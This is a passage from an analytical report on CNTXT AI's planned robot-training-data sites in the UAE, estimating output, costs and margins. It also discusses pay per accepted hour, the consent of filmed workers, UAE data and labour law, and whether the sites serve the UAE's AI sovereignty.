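| Stations | 56 | 93 | 60 |
| Recorded hours per station per day | 0.9 | 3.5 | 12 |
| Working days per month | 22 | 26 | 26 |
| Share accepted | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Accepted hours per month | About 550 | About 6,800 | About 11,200 |

The twelvefold range between the low and high cases comes mostly from the recorded hours, which depend on the length of AgiBot's demonstrations. Those could be longer now than in the public collection. AgiBot may also count only data points that have already passed review, in which case the last factor would be 1 and the high case would rise to about 8,500 hours.

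Both cases assume that robots fill the whole 30,000 square feet. CNTXT AI also wants areas for testing robots and preparing them for customers, and it is dividing the space between two cities, each of which will need its own offices and storage. Output will therefore probably be well below the high case, perhaps 1,000 to 4,000 accepted hours a month once the sites are running smoothly. An order like Robo.ai's could take from less than eight months at the top of that range to two and a half years at the bottom.

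The planner's 12 hours would be realistic for stations without robots, where people work with cameras or handheld grippers. *HandUMI* reports recording 101 towel folds with almost no gaps, so a person might well record six hours in an eight-hour shift, or 12 over two shifts.

If CNTXT AI later publishes a total, a customer would need separate figures for the hours recorded by people and by robots to know what it was buying. Suppose the site has 30 stations where people record for 12 hours a day, and 30 robots that each record for two. If it operates 26 days a month and 60% of the recorded hours are accepted, it would deliver about 6,550 hours a month, 86% of which would contain no robot movements.

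Abu Sheikh told Al Bayan that he wants CNTXT AI to become one of the world's leading suppliers of robot training data. The building could not produce enough data to make it one by volume. Generalist was collecting more in a week than the planner's example would produce in three, and the UAE sites will probably produce much less than the example. If CNTXT AI becomes a large supplier, most of its hours of data will come from phones and recorders in other people's homes and workplaces.

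### What an hour has to earn

Neither Robo.ai's release nor CNTXT AI's November statement gives a price per hour, but a rough upper limit can be worked out from Robo.ai's accounts. If Robo.ai had delivered the order at an even pace, it would have supplied about 11,300 hours by the end of June. Its revenue was at most $0.7 million, so the price would have been at most about $60 an hour. If it was on course only for its 10,000-hour baseline, it would have supplied about 5,000 hours, at no more than $140 each. Robo.ai could have charged more if it delivered fewer hours or had not yet booked the sales.

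If an operator costs the company $5 an hour, a figure assumed purely for illustration, staffing one robot for 17 hours a day costs $85. Dividing that by the daily accepted hours in the high and low cases gives an operator cost of between $30 and $190 per accepted hour. A $27,500 robot that lasts three years adds between $10 and $75 per accepted hour, and rent, engineers, reviewers and repairs add more.

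On these assumptions, teleoperated data costs between $40 and $265 an hour before overheads. At a price of $60 an hour, CNTXT AI could make money only if its sites ran near the high case. Yao told 36Kr that labour costs ten times as much in the United States as in China, which gives Chinese sites a large advantage. Sites in the UAE can hire workers from low-wage countries, but they have no obvious cost advantage over sites in Shanghai or Karur.

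Recordings of people are much cheaper. At the same $5 hourly wage, if people record for six hours of an eight-hour shift and 60% of that is accepted, labour costs about $11 per accepted hour. If people record at home, the company doesn't pay for a room either. There is little reason to rent space in Dubai for work that a contributor with a phone can do in a real kitchen. To justify the rent, the company has to use the building for what the app cannot deliver, mainly robot movements, force readings and tests.

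The amount of data CNTXT AI must sell to recover $50 million depends on its margin, which is the price of each hour of data minus the cost of producing it.

| Margin per accepted hour | Hours needed to recover $50 million | Years at the high case | Years at the planner's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 5,000,000 | 62 | 37 |
| $50 | 1,000,000 | 12 | 7 |
| $200 | 250,000 | 3 | 2 |

In the low case, recovering the $50 million would take 38 years even at a margin of $200 an hour, so selling hours from the UAE sites would be a poor way to recover the whole sum. This test is too harsh in one respect, because the $50 million also covers the United States, distribution and robots that may go to customers. If the UAE sites received $10 million, every period in the table would be a fifth as long.

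Reselling recordings would change the result even more, because a recording costs the same to make whether one customer buys it or ten do. If CNTXT AI keeps the rights and licenses an hour to five laboratories at $60 each, it earns $300. This works best for general recordings of household and workplace tasks. Customers that pay for data from their own robot in a copy of their warehouse will usually insist on exclusive rights, and they should have to pay much more for them.

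The company may not need the sites to pay for themselves. Fifty million dollars is a sixth of the committed revenue it reports, and a site where customers can watch robots at work may help it win other contracts.

### Free data, rival suppliers and customers that record for themselves

CNTXT AI has to compete with free data. AgiBot has released a million robot recordings, and Hub Labs and Ropedia have each published about 10,000 hours of footage of people at work. A laboratory that wants general footage of hands and objects can start with these datasets. CNTXT AI's building would take months or years to produce as much.

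Prices for general recordings are therefore likely to fall, although this is a forecast, because there is no series of published prices. Under the EgoScale law, each additional hour of the same kind of recording is worth less to the main customers as their collections grow, which is another reason to expect lower prices. Generalist also found that its suppliers' datasets differed little in prediction error, and buyers who see suppliers as interchangeable tend to choose the cheapest.

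The largest customers may stop buying data. AgiBot, a robot maker, considered outside data, rejected it and built its own centre. Its factory in Lin-gang produced more than 1,500 humanoids in less than a year, and the company was aiming for 10,000 a year with a second factory. Robots can record data while they work, as Ambi Robotics's package sorters do, so a maker with thousands in use would have little need for a supplier with 90 robots.

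That point may be some way off. Leikeji calculates that a humanoid which replaces two workers in an electronics factory saves about 140,000 yuan a year in wages but costs 180,000 in depreciation and maintenance. At a loss of 40,000 yuan a year, few factories will buy robots in large numbers, so robot makers will still have to pay for much of their data. But low robot sales also put CNTXT AI at risk, because its customers would be paying with investors' money rather than income from robots, and they could cut their orders quickly if funding became scarce.

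Robot companies have good reason to use an outside supplier. Smaller ones may not want to lease a building, hire 200 operators and furnish a supermarket for a six-month project. Zhu described the Robo.ai order as a move from "heavy-asset operations" to something more like renting cloud computing. Even Generalist, which collects data on a vast scale, has used outside partners.

AgiBot planned to add 1,000 square metres, partly for environments built to clients' requirements, which seems to be the safer part of this market. CNTXT AI could do the same and charge for access to rooms, operators and repeatable tests, using the customer's own robots. The data would then fit the customer's machine, solving the problem Yao complained about, and CNTXT AI would depend less on the price of an hour of data. Its 500 partner companies could help if they let customers move from the mock room to a real hotel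 or factory. But CNTXT AI would compete with AgiBot for this work too, and AgiBot can supply the robots as well as the rooms.

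## The people recorded: pay, consent and the law

CNTXT AI's robotics data collectors will probably supply most of its hours. The company describes their job in almost the same words in Beirut, Riyadh and Pakistan.

### The job in the advertisements

Collectors prepare each scene before they record it. The scenarios include handling objects and moving through a space. In Pakistan, CNTXT AI also wants collectors to help run humanoid or mobile robots, calibrate the cameras and sensors, and log every session and fault. It judges them by the volume and quality of the data, how closely they follow the protocol, and how much they reduce errors and rework. They must comply with "data privacy and security requirements", but the advertisement doesn't list any.

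The advertisements leave the working conditions unclear. The Pakistani job is part-time and remote, yet it includes laboratory work with robots, which is hard to do from home. For the part-time job in Riyadh, CNTXT AI lists experience in technical or hardware roles, but the advertisement also includes the line "No experience required", which the job board may have added. CNTXT AI lists the Beirut job as full-time, but on its careers page it offers collectors in several countries payment per accepted hour. A full-time collector in Beirut may therefore receive a salary, or may work full-time hours without knowing how much they will earn that month. None of the advertisements gives a pay rate.

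### What payment per accepted hour means

Suppose a collector records for ten hours and reviewers accept six. The collector then earns 60% of the stated rate for each hour of recording. In general:

pay per hour worked = stated rate × accepted hours / hours worked

Other companies do publish rates. An American advertisement on the recruitment site Handshake offers $10 per approved hour for filming at home. Someone who filmed for ten hours and had six approved would earn $60, or $6 an hour. If setting up and uploading took another two hours, that would fall to $5 an hour. Workstream offers $22 for each hour of usable data from on-site sessions and hires people as independent contractors, who don't have an employee's right to a minimum wage or overtime pay in the United States. Claru, which also pays per accepted hour, warns contributors that they may have to record failed footage again.

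It is reasonable to pay only for accepted recordings, because paying for every hour would reward people for leaving the camera running while they did nothing. But collectors then also lose pay when instructions are unclear, a sensor is faulty or a reviewer is unusually strict. If CNTXT AI filtered recordings as strictly as Ma and colleagues did, and did so before paying, its collectors would earn less than half the advertised rate.

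### People who value the income

Several people who film their own housework told reporters they were pleased with the pay. Nagireddy Sriramyachandra, a 25-year-old Indian housewife who slices mangoes with a phone strapped to her head, earns 250 rupees, just over two dollars, for an hour of video. "Who else will give you 250 rupees an hour just for doing housework?" she asked in Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026).

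Gao Bo, a mother in her fifties in China's Shandong province, films her chores for six hours a day at 20 yuan ($3) an hour. She told Rest of World that nobody had paid her to cook and do laundry before, and the work lets her look after her teenage son. Her flat is now spotless because she cleans it again every day. Chinese companies offer about the same rate, or 200 yuan a day, to people who record with handheld grippers, according to The Standard.

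Work at a dedicated site seems to be duller. SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026) summarises Rest of World's visit to a centre run by a Shanghai start-up, where young people in virtual reality headsets and exoskeletons repeat an action, such as opening a microwave door, hundreds of times. A 20-year-old computer science student who works there part-time called it "a fine gig, though it's a bit boring". This is the closest description of what operators in CNTXT AI's buildings might do, but it relies largely on the account of one part-time worker, who could leave more easily than someone supporting a family.

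The News Minute reported that the staffing company Instawork advertised a fixed salary of 25,000 rupees a month for scripted household tasks in a rented flat in Bengaluru, India. The job had shifts, a supervisor and training before the first day.

| Source | Work | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Dawn | Filming one's own housework, India | 250 rupees per hour of video |
| Rest of World | Filming one's own housework, China | 20 yuan an hour |
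| The Standard | Recording with handheld grippers, China | About 20 yuan an hour or 200 yuan a day |
| The News Minute | Scripted tasks in a rented flat, India | 25,000 rupees a month |
| Handshake | Filming at home, United States | $10 per approved hour |
| Workstream | On-site sessions, United States | $22 per hour of usable data |

People can be glad of the income and still have few alternatives. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) surveyed people who label data and do similar tasks through online platforms, which is work related to robot recording. Three out of four respondents depended on platforms to pay their bills, and 83% gave financial necessity as their main motive. They averaged $58.76 a month and 12.3 hours a week, which implies about $1.10 an hour. CNTXT AI could offer much more than that and still pay little by the standards of its American customers.

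The price of recordings limits how much companies can pay the people they record. An openDemocracy investigation, republished by The Wire, cites an estimate that robotics laboratories may spend over $1.5 billion in three years on between 100 million and a billion hours of footage. That is roughly between $1.50 and $15 an hour. At the lower price, a company could not pay even Sriramyachandra's rate. It would have to record people whom someone else was already paying, such as factory workers.

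### Factory workers who did not know why they wore cameras

The openDemocracy report is the most detailed account of recording in factories. Its reporter, Anumeha Yadav, spoke to 20 workers at two garment factories near Delhi, one belonging to Pearl Apparel and the other to Pearl Global, an unrelated company that supplies brands such as Zara and Gap. For two weeks in late March and early April 2026, teams arrived each morning and put cameras made by the start-up Egolab.AI on the heads of tailors and helpers.

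Supervisors told some workers that clients would see the quality of their sewing and order more. They told one that the footage was for "training", without saying whose. A few tailors at Pearl Apparel opened the cameras, put the memory cards in their phones and found three-minute clips that included everything they had said. Others complained that the devices grew hot and gave them headaches. Veena Devi said that whenever she took hers off, her supervisor told her to put it back on. The workers received a carton of mango drink for two weeks of recording.

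The factories had a separate reason to cooperate, because Egolab offered them free "efficiency reports" drawn from the same footage. A sample report put 51% of idle time down to socialising and noted that workers had gathered near the wearer of one camera between 2:00 and 3:30 pm. Workers who recorded examples for a robot were therefore also supplying evidence against themselves and their colleagues.

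Many stopped cooperating. They took the cameras off when they went to the toilet and didn't put them back on, or removed them so often that the footage was useless. The trial ended soon after workers at Pearl Global had stopped work twice in a dispute over pay. The refusals probably helped end it, although Egolab may have planned a short trial all along.

NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons in Karur, India, six days a week for $90 a month. She was wearing a camera for the third time and learned from the NPR reporter that the recordings were for training robots. NPR found that other people in India sign up because they are paid by the hour for the data.

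A Dailymotion video shows a textile company in the same town, possibly a different company, where about 20 workers produce 100 to 150 hours of footage in an eight-hour shift. A speaker in the video says all the employees have consented. At Sriramyachandra's rate, those hours would cost 25,000 to 37,500 rupees a day, so a data company has a strong incentive to record people doing work their employer already pays for.

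Workers disagree about whether robots will replace them. Sonu Kumar, a tailor at Pearl Global, said he would rather not have worn the camera if it was for training a robot. His colleague Chintu Pal thought that no machine could do the job yet, because otherwise the owners would already have chased the poor away. DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) also reports fears of surveillance and lost jobs. The head of Objectways told NPR that he expects robots to cost more than people in India. That is plausible for now, but an exporter's workers could still lose orders to robots in a richer country.

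These reports rely on small numbers of people whom journalists chose to interview, so they can't show how common such treatment is. None of them investigated CNTXT AI, so they aren't evidence of conditions there. But they show what to ask about any company that records in other firms' workplaces, as CNTXT AI does with its 500 partners.

### Consent when the employer provides the camera

CNTXT AI says it records "with consent", uses software and people to review each submission, and checks the origin of the data before delivery. It has given little detail on how any of these safeguards works.

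Reviewers can catch a blurred image or a visible face, and an origin check might establish who made a recording, when and on which device. Neither check would show whether a hotel manager told the cleaners to take part, because footage from willing and reluctant cleaners looks the same. CNTXT AI would have to depend on the consent itself, and a written assurance is weak evidence that consent was voluntary. Egolab also told factories that workers "opt in voluntarily" and could withdraw at any time.

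*RoboCap-10k* (2026), a dataset recorded with cameras built into caps, describes much better terms. Employees of partner companies in 11 countries wore the caps during ordinary shifts of 6 to 12 hours. Each person signed a consent form and was paid on top of normal wages, and the companies signed data agreements before recording began. The caps recorded no sound, and nobody was to use the footage to judge a worker's performance.

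Two weaknesses remain. The collectors left compliance with local labour and privacy law to the partners, who employ the people recorded and have power over them. The caps also stayed on the partners' premises, holding one to three days of recordings before anyone moved the files. Unless the recordings were encrypted, a manager could have watched them.

The best test of consent is what happens to workers who refuse to be recorded. CNTXT AI could have its own staff ask each worker in private, in a language the worker reads, and keep the answer from the worker's supervisor. It could also publish the share of workers who refuse. If nobody in a factory of 500 workers refused, the most likely explanation would be that they didn't feel able to.

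Informal agreements cause trouble even where there is no employer. In *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them*, Kava (2026) interviewed Nagraj, a grocer who wore an Instawork camera in his own shop. Unlike the Delhi tailors, he knew the footage was for a robot, but he had nothing in writing. After five days he had been paid for two. Other vendors said the terms changed within days, according to Kava's *In a Bengaluru market, vendors hired to train AI systems*. Without a contract, they could not prove what Instawork had promised.

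### Guests, patients and people who change their minds

Nagraj's camera also recorded his customers as they passed money across the counter, but a collector cannot consent on other people's behalf. *IndEgo* (2025), a dataset of industrial work, acknowledges that worn cameras capture the surroundings, speech and other people as well as the wearer.

The usual remedy is to blur faces and remove sound before releasing the data. This helps hide people's identities from the final customer, but they have still been recorded, and reviewers or annotators may see the original footage. Egolab said it blurred faces and muted voices in the data it passed on. The tailors heard their own conversations on the memory cards, but those were the raw files, so Egolab's statement may still be true. Blurring faces also leaves other private details visible, such as a guest's medicine on the bedside table or a name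 on an envelope.

Hotels could reduce the risk by recording only after guests have checked out. This is harder in care homes, where a resident with dementia may be unable to agree to recording and a relative who depends on the home may find it hard to refuse. Workers at an elderly care centre in the Chinese city of Suqian have worn head cameras for a data programme by the retailer JD.com, Rest of World reported. Another approach is to offer something in exchange for consent. The start-up Human Archive gives customers of its partner companies lower prices if they agree to recording, according to Trend Hunter's *Egocentric Data Capture Devices*. But a customer who accepts a discount on cleaning can't consent for a flatmate.

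Withdrawing consent is simple only before delivery, when the company can delete the file. After a sale, the company must also get each customer to delete its copies, which requires a clause in the contract. If the data is public, as *RoboCap-10k* and *HubEgo-100K* are, nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. Once a laboratory has trained a policy on the recording, deleting the file doesn't remove what the policy learned from it. The only sure way to remove that is to retrain without the person's data, and no laboratory is likely to do this for one request.

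Anonymity makes withdrawal harder, because a company that has cut every link between a person and a file can't find that person's file. CNTXT AI pays by the accepted hour, so it must keep that link at least until it pays. *HABIT* (2026), a dataset for training robots to work around people, documents a consent procedure and a system for withdrawing. Its collectors were full-time staff on salaries above the local minimum wage, which made them easy to trace. The same system would be harder to run for 100,000 contributors and several customers, but a contract could at least state how late a person can withdraw with full effect.

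### Which data law applies in the UAE

The UAE's general privacy law, Federal Decree-Law 45 of 2021, has been in force since January 2022. It applies to companies based in the country even when the people in their data live abroad, so it would cover recordings that a contributor in Beirut sends to a CNTXT AI office in Dubai. The law exempts companies in free zones that have their own data protection laws, mainly the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) and Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM).

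The federal law probably applies to CNTXT-FZCO, the company behind the phone app, because neither financial centre normally uses the FZCO suffix. CNTXT AI may have another company in Abu Dhabi, where many start-ups register in ADGM, and a company registered there would follow ADGM's rules. A collector would need the name of the legal entity on the consent form to know which law applies.

Under the federal law, a company generally needs consent to process personal data. One exception covers processing needed to carry out a contract with the person concerned. CNTXT AI might rely on this for a collector who has agreed to sell recordings. The exception would not cover a hotel guest, who has no contract with the company, and it would be hard to apply to a partner's employee, whose contract is for cleaning rooms. The law also has no general exception for a company's "legitimate interests", which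 businesses in Europe often use instead of consent.

Under the federal law, consent must be specific, clear and provable, and the company must tell people that they can withdraw it. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful, so a robot control policy trained before the withdrawal would probably be safe from challenge. The person can also ask for the recording to be erased. The rules of the DIFC and ADGM financial centres expressly require consent to be freely given, but the federal law does not. A factory worker who signed because a supervisor was watching would therefore have a stronger case under the financial centres' rules.

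Enforcement is the larger weakness. The government was supposed to issue implementing rules within six months, and companies would then have another six months to comply, but the rules had not appeared by 2025. Unless the government has issued them since, companies have no compliance deadline, and many details are missing, including the list of penalties. The law still describes what CNTXT AI ought to do, but a collector would have trouble getting anyone to act on a complaint.

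DIFC and ADGM have working data protection regulators. The DIFC law dates from 2020 and the ADGM regulations from 2021, and both resemble European law. ADGM can impose fines of up to $28 million, and people harmed by a breach of the DIFC law have been able to sue in the DIFC courts since July 2025. CNTXT AI could voluntarily apply one of these standards to all its recordings to reassure customers.

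Many of the likely buyers are American, so the rules on sending data abroad matter. The federal law allows transfers to countries with adequate protection, but the list of approved countries depends on the same unfinished system. Otherwise, a company can use a contract that binds the recipient to equivalent safeguards, or get the person's express consent to the transfer. DIFC and ADGM offer similar routes, with standard clauses that a company can copy. Under any of these laws, a consent form that mentions only "training robots" would be a poor basis for sending footage of someone's home to the United States.

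Recordings may also fall under the law of the place where people make them. Saudi Arabia's data protection law, which limits data exports, would matter for the collectors in Riyadh. Pakistan had no general data protection law in 2025, and India has delayed most of its consent rules until mid-2027, according to The Wire. In the United States, the advertisement on Handshake excludes residents of Texas, Washington and Illinois, probably because all three states have laws on biometric data.

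Two other UAE laws protect bystanders more strongly. Under the 2021 cybercrime law, photographing people or recording their conversations without consent in order to invade their privacy is an offence punishable by at least six months in prison, a fine of 150,000 to 500,000 dirhams, or both. A cleaner filming a bed has no such intent, but a guest who appears in the video might still complain to the police about the cleaner, who recorded it. For hospitals, a 2019 law on health information generally bars companies from storing patients' data outside the country or sending it abroad without an exemption. Footage of a nurse treating a patient would probably count as patient data, so CNTXT AI could not handle it like warehouse footage.

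### Labour law and migrant workers

Foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of the UAE's population and do most of its private-sector work. For most of them, the right to live there depends on a job. A hotel cleaner who refuses to wear a recorder and loses the job has a limited time to find another or leave the country. Even a polite request from an employer therefore puts more pressure on a foreign worker than on a citizen.

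Federal Decree-Law 33 of 2021, the main labour law for private companies, gives this cleaner some protection. It prohibits employers from forcing people to work and sets normal hours at eight a day, with extra pay for overtime. Except in emergencies, an employer needs the worker's written agreement to assign work outside the contract. Producing robot data could count as such work if the cleaner has to repeat tasks for the camera, but this is harder to argue if the cleaner only wears a cap during a normal shift. DIFC and ADGM have separate employment rules.

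UAE law does not guarantee extra pay for being recorded or set a general minimum wage for foreign workers. It also does not provide for trade unions, and workers who strike risk losing their jobs and having to leave the country. The tailors near Delhi could resist the cameras together, but migrants in a Dubai warehouse would mostly have to complain individually to the labour ministry. They would first need to work out whether to complain about their employer or about CNTXT AI.

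App contributors probably count as independent sellers of recordings, not employees, in which case they would have no right to overtime pay or sick leave. Foreign residents generally need a permit to work for anyone other than their sponsor, and it is unclear whether filming one's own dinner for money counts as work. CNTXT AI could settle the question by asking the ministry before it recruits widely in the UAE.

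Domestic workers are the hardest case. They are covered by a separate 2022 law, live in their employer's home and do the same chores that the phone app asks people to film. An employer could open the account, strap the phone to the housekeeper's head and keep the payment. There are no reports of this happening with CNTXT AI's app, but a reviewer who sees only hands washing dishes could not detect it.

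## Whether the facilities add to the UAE's control over AI

Asked by Combs whether the planned sites would support the UAE's AI sovereignty, Abu Sheikh answered "Absolutely 100 per cent", according to EconoTimes. That is too strong, because CNTXT AI sells mostly to American customers and will probably depend on imported robots and chips. A weaker claim is plausible, depending on what sovereignty means.

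The National's *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* (2026) explains that "sovereign" AI in the UAE usually means that domestic law, not a foreign cloud provider, governs sensitive work such as health care, finance, defence and government data. Eric Leandri, who runs the UAE software company Aleria, estimated in the article that only 30% of work needs sovereign AI. A video of someone folding towels in Beirut is unlikely to need it, though footage from a hospital would.

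*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, from the Stanford University research institute HAI, defines sovereignty more broadly, as a state's capacity to make its own decisions about developing, using and governing AI while still relying on others to some degree. This definition is a fairer test for a robot data facility, because the facility could help the UAE train its own robot policies or judge foreign robots before buying them.

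### Owners and their ties to the state

The best evidence for Abu Sheikh's claim is AI71's investment in CNTXT AI. The Advanced Technology Research Council, an Abu Dhabi government body, launched AI71 in 2023 to build products on the work of its Technology Innovation Institute, which developed the Falcon language models. Reda Nidhakou, the AI71 board member who endorsed the June funding round, is also chief executive of VentureOne, according to Wamda. VentureOne is the council's company for turning research into businesses, so CNTXT AI has a backer close to the people who direct much of Abu Dhabi's state research.

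CNTXT AI lists TII as a research partner in *Our story*. It says in *Drive Real-World Impact with the Right Partner* that it works with AI71 on Arabic data for sovereign AI models in the UAE. Although this work concerns language rather than robots, a company that already prepares data for state-linked developers could supply them with robot recordings more easily than a newcomer.

AI71 might also resist a plan to move the sites abroad or sell the company to a foreign buyer. Its power to stop one depends on its stake and voting rights, which the June release did not disclose. BlueFive, the other lead investor, also led a $250 million round for CargoX in the same month and had recently bought stakes in several mobility companies, EnterpriseAM reported. Investment firms like this normally sell their holdings after some years, and the highest bidder may be foreign, so BlueFive is less of a safeguard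 than AI71.

### Rights to the recordings

CNTXT AI's *KLKT App — Terms and Conditions* states that people who record with the phone app contract with CNTXT FZCO. Any rights they give up therefore go first to a company in the UAE, even if they live in Lebanon or Pakistan. CNTXT AI's *KLKT App — Privacy Policy* also covers disclosing and transferring recordings, which a business that sells data has to do.

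The UAE's control over AI depends more on CNTXT AI's contracts with customers than on where the facilities are. If the company sells copies of its data and keeps the right to reuse it, a UAE laboratory could train on the same data as a laboratory in California. UAE laboratories could not use the data if the company sells exclusive rights to it. CNTXT AI has not announced which kind of contract it uses for robot data.

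Shared copies of the recordings could help UAE researchers a lot. Under the EgoScale scaling law, extra recordings help most when the existing collection is small, so a UAE laboratory could learn more from a batch than the American company that paid for it. Judging by Kareer and colleagues' results, the laboratory would probably also need robot data, so the teleoperated recordings from Dubai and Abu Dhabi would be the most useful to share.

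Storing the data in the UAE is the easiest part of the claim to satisfy. At 4,000 accepted hours a month and 100 gigabytes an hour, the sites would produce about 5 petabytes of recordings a year, which an ordinary data centre can hold. CNTXT AI's *Arabic-first AI. Built for Accuracy and Compliance* offers "100% in-region processing and validation" and sovereign hosting for the company's Arabic AI services. Robot data may be handled differently, and "region" could mean the whole Gulf.

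Local storage gives the UAE authority over the copy in Abu Dhabi, but little authority over a copy that a customer has already downloaded in the United States. For that copy, the UAE would have to rely on the sales contract.

### American customers

Most of the $300 million that CNTXT AI reports comes from American hyperscalers, AI developers and large enterprises, according to Saraya. The figure covers the whole company, and robot data could have a different mix of buyers. The new office near San Francisco will also serve American government agencies that want AI infrastructure and expertise for projects in the Middle East, according to CairoScene.

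Customers like these have a lot of influence over a data company because they choose the tasks, the type of robot and the standard for accepting an hour of data. If a few large American laboratories started collecting their own data, CNTXT AI might have to close rooms in Dubai, even if the UAE wanted them to stay open.

The recordings may also strengthen foreign models more than local ones. An American company could buy footage of hotel work, use it to train a robot and sell that robot to a hotel in Dubai. The hotel would get a better robot, but nobody in the UAE would gain any say over how it worked or what the next version cost. Soliman (2026) writes in *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, a primer for the Middle East Institute in Washington, that Gulf states want to move beyond extracting raw resources and low-level processing, but selling recordings for others to train on is close to both.

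Exports can still pay for buildings and engineers in the UAE that local demand would not yet support, and a supplier that foreign laboratories depend on has some bargaining power. CNTXT AI probably has little of that power, because Generalist found only small differences between its suppliers' data. Phenomenal World (2026) raises a similar doubt about the Gulf's whole alliance with Washington and Silicon Valley, which it says could become either a source of growth or an acute vulnerability.

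### Robots, chips and skills

CNTXT AI has not named its robot supplier. Most humanoid robots on sale come from China or the United States, so the company will probably import them, along with spare parts and software updates. Its three listed technology partners are all American. The sites would therefore do little to reduce the UAE's dependence on foreign equipment, and buying dozens of robots might increase it.

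Skills are a more promising part of the claim. CNTXT is hiring a lead robotics engineer and a lead machine learning engineer in Abu Dhabi. The robotics engineer has to make sure customers accept every hour recorded, which requires knowing how sensors fail and what makes a recording usable for training. Few people anywhere have this experience, and it would be useful to any UAE company training robots.

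However, much of the work happens outside the UAE. CNTXT AI advertised for a robotics data engineer in England, preferably someone who had worked directly with humanoid robots. Recordings that its collectors make abroad add to the company's data without training anyone in the UAE.

Most workers at the UAE sites will probably be foreigners, who might have to leave the country if the company failed and would take their experience with them. Other local employers reduce this risk. For example, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi has advertised for a *Robotics Data Engineer* with many of the same skills, such as synchronising sensors and checking recordings. An engineer could move from CNTXT AI to the university without leaving the city, but a teleoperator whose experience is in using a headset to control a robot for tasks such as opening microwave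 doors would find it harder to move.

### Testing robots before buying them

The sites could help the UAE most by testing robots. For example, a hotel group in Dubai might be choosing between an American humanoid and a Chinese one. The makers' videos show each robot at its best. In a mock hotel room, the group could give both robots the same 50 beds to make, count the failures and see what happens when a guest walks in. It could then reject a bad robot or negotiate a lower price.

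This would increase the UAE's control, as Stanford HAI uses the term, even though other countries made the robots and trained the policies. A hospital or government department could do the same before letting a robot near patients or the public. It would also require far fewer hours of recording than training a competitive policy.

For this to work, UAE buyers need access to the rooms at a reasonable price, and the testers have to report failures honestly. CNTXT AI has a conflict of interest because it plans to spend part of its $50 million on distribution, and a company that earns money from placing robots has a reason to pass them in tests. MBZUAI or TII could largely solve this problem by running the tests in CNTXT AI's rooms and publishing the results.

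### Other robotics projects

CNTXT AI's plan is one of several robotics efforts in the UAE or with its money:

| Project | Date | Money or commitment | What the UAE could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TII and NVIDIA laboratory, Abu Dhabi | Launched 22 September 2025 | No sum given | Research, robot software and trained engineers |
| MBZUAI's Robot Learning Laboratory | Recruiting, date not given | No sum given | Robot datasets and research staff |
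| Investment in Maven Robotics | September 2026 | Part or all of a $100 million round | A stake in a Silicon Valley company |
| Robbyant's regional partnership | October 2026 | Memorandum of understanding | Robots adapted to the region |
| LinkerBot's search for partners | October 2026 | Exploring partnerships | Another source of robot parts |
| CNTXT AI's facilities | Announced October 2026 | Up to $50 million, shared with the US and the wider region | Recordings, test rooms and some skilled jobs |

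The laboratory run by TII and NVIDIA comes closest to what Abu Sheikh describes. It was NVIDIA's first AI Technology Centre in the Middle East, according to bne IntelliNews' *NVIDIA and TII establish Middle East's first joint AI and robotics laboratory* (2025). Its engineers combine TII's Falcon models with NVIDIA's Thor robotics chip, and are testing four-legged robots for desert inspections and robotic arms that adapt to changes in manufacturing. Khaleej Times' *Inside Abu Dhabi's Nvidia lab* reports that young engineers from the UAE will learn there to build technology locally instead of importing it.

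This laboratory uses models from Abu Dhabi but American chips, so it also leaves the UAE dependent on a foreign supplier. However, it trains policies and keeps the results, whereas a data company may sell its recordings without training anything. CNTXT AI would have a much stronger case for sovereignty if it gave this laboratory or MBZUAI regular access to its robot data. It already has the contacts but has not announced such an arrangement.

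UAE investors are also funding robotics work outside the country. Shorooq, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, and Presight, an AI company controlled by the Abu Dhabi group G42, backed Maven Robotics' $100 million funding round, according to Disrupts' *Maven Robotics raises $100M as Gulf capital backs physical AI* (2026). The round is twice CNTXT AI's whole robotics budget. An investor may learn early what works and get a say in the company's decisions, but the engineers and the technology remain in California.

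Chinese companies offer an alternative to American suppliers. *Chinese companies seek Gulf partnerships as physical AI takes shape* (Essaid, 2026) reports that LinkerBot, which makes robotic hands, is exploring partnerships in the UAE. *Robbyant, AFDE sign MoU to advance embodied AI adoption* (Evertiq, 2026) reports that Robbyant, the robotics company of China's Ant Group, has agreed to work with the Arab Federation for Digital Economy on adapting and selling robots in the Middle East. Neither announcement commits anyone in the UAE to buying robots. But UAE buyers could bargain harder if they had suppliers from two rival countries, especially if they also had somewhere to compare the machines. Robo.ai's venture in Dubai, which also plans to use robots from East Asia, could compete with CNTXT AI to some extent.

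### Whether robot data is a government goal

The UAE launched its National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031 in October 2017. Its priority sectors are water, transport, energy, logistics, tourism, health care and cybersecurity, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Sand to Silicon* (2026). Robot data is not among them, and the firm's account of the country's AI institutions and projects doesn't mention it. Dubai has had a separate programme to promote robotics and automation since 2022, but promoting the use of robots is a different goal from producing the data that trains them.

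The facilities fit the government's broader aims, though many AI companies could claim the same. CNTXT AI wants recordings from logistics, hotels and health care, which overlap with three of the seven priority sectors. The UAE also wants to depend less on imported hardware and expertise, according to GPS Daily's *Oil rich UAE turns to AI to grease economy*. A public contract, a grant or a requirement to share data with UAE researchers would be better evidence that the government sees these sites as part of its plans, but none has been announced.

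### American export rules and the Iran war

American export rules matter a great deal to the UAE's data centres but probably much less to rooms for recording robots. EnterpriseAM reported that the UAE could receive 500,000 NVIDIA chips a year under an agreement with Washington. The two governments have discussed how to stop AI technology from reaching China and keep Chinese AI companies out of American-linked data centres in the UAE. The partnership they announced in May 2025 covers the security of AI models, chips and data, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

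None of these accounts mentions robot recordings. A recording site needs cameras, robots and fairly ordinary computers, so limits on the most advanced chips would affect CNTXT AI mainly if it started training large robot-control policies in the UAE. Its choice of partners could cause more trouble. If it equipped its facilities mainly with Chinese robots or sold data to Chinese robot makers, American customers might worry about where their data was going. The company's dependence on those customers could then limit the UAE's choice of suppliers, even without a formal ban.

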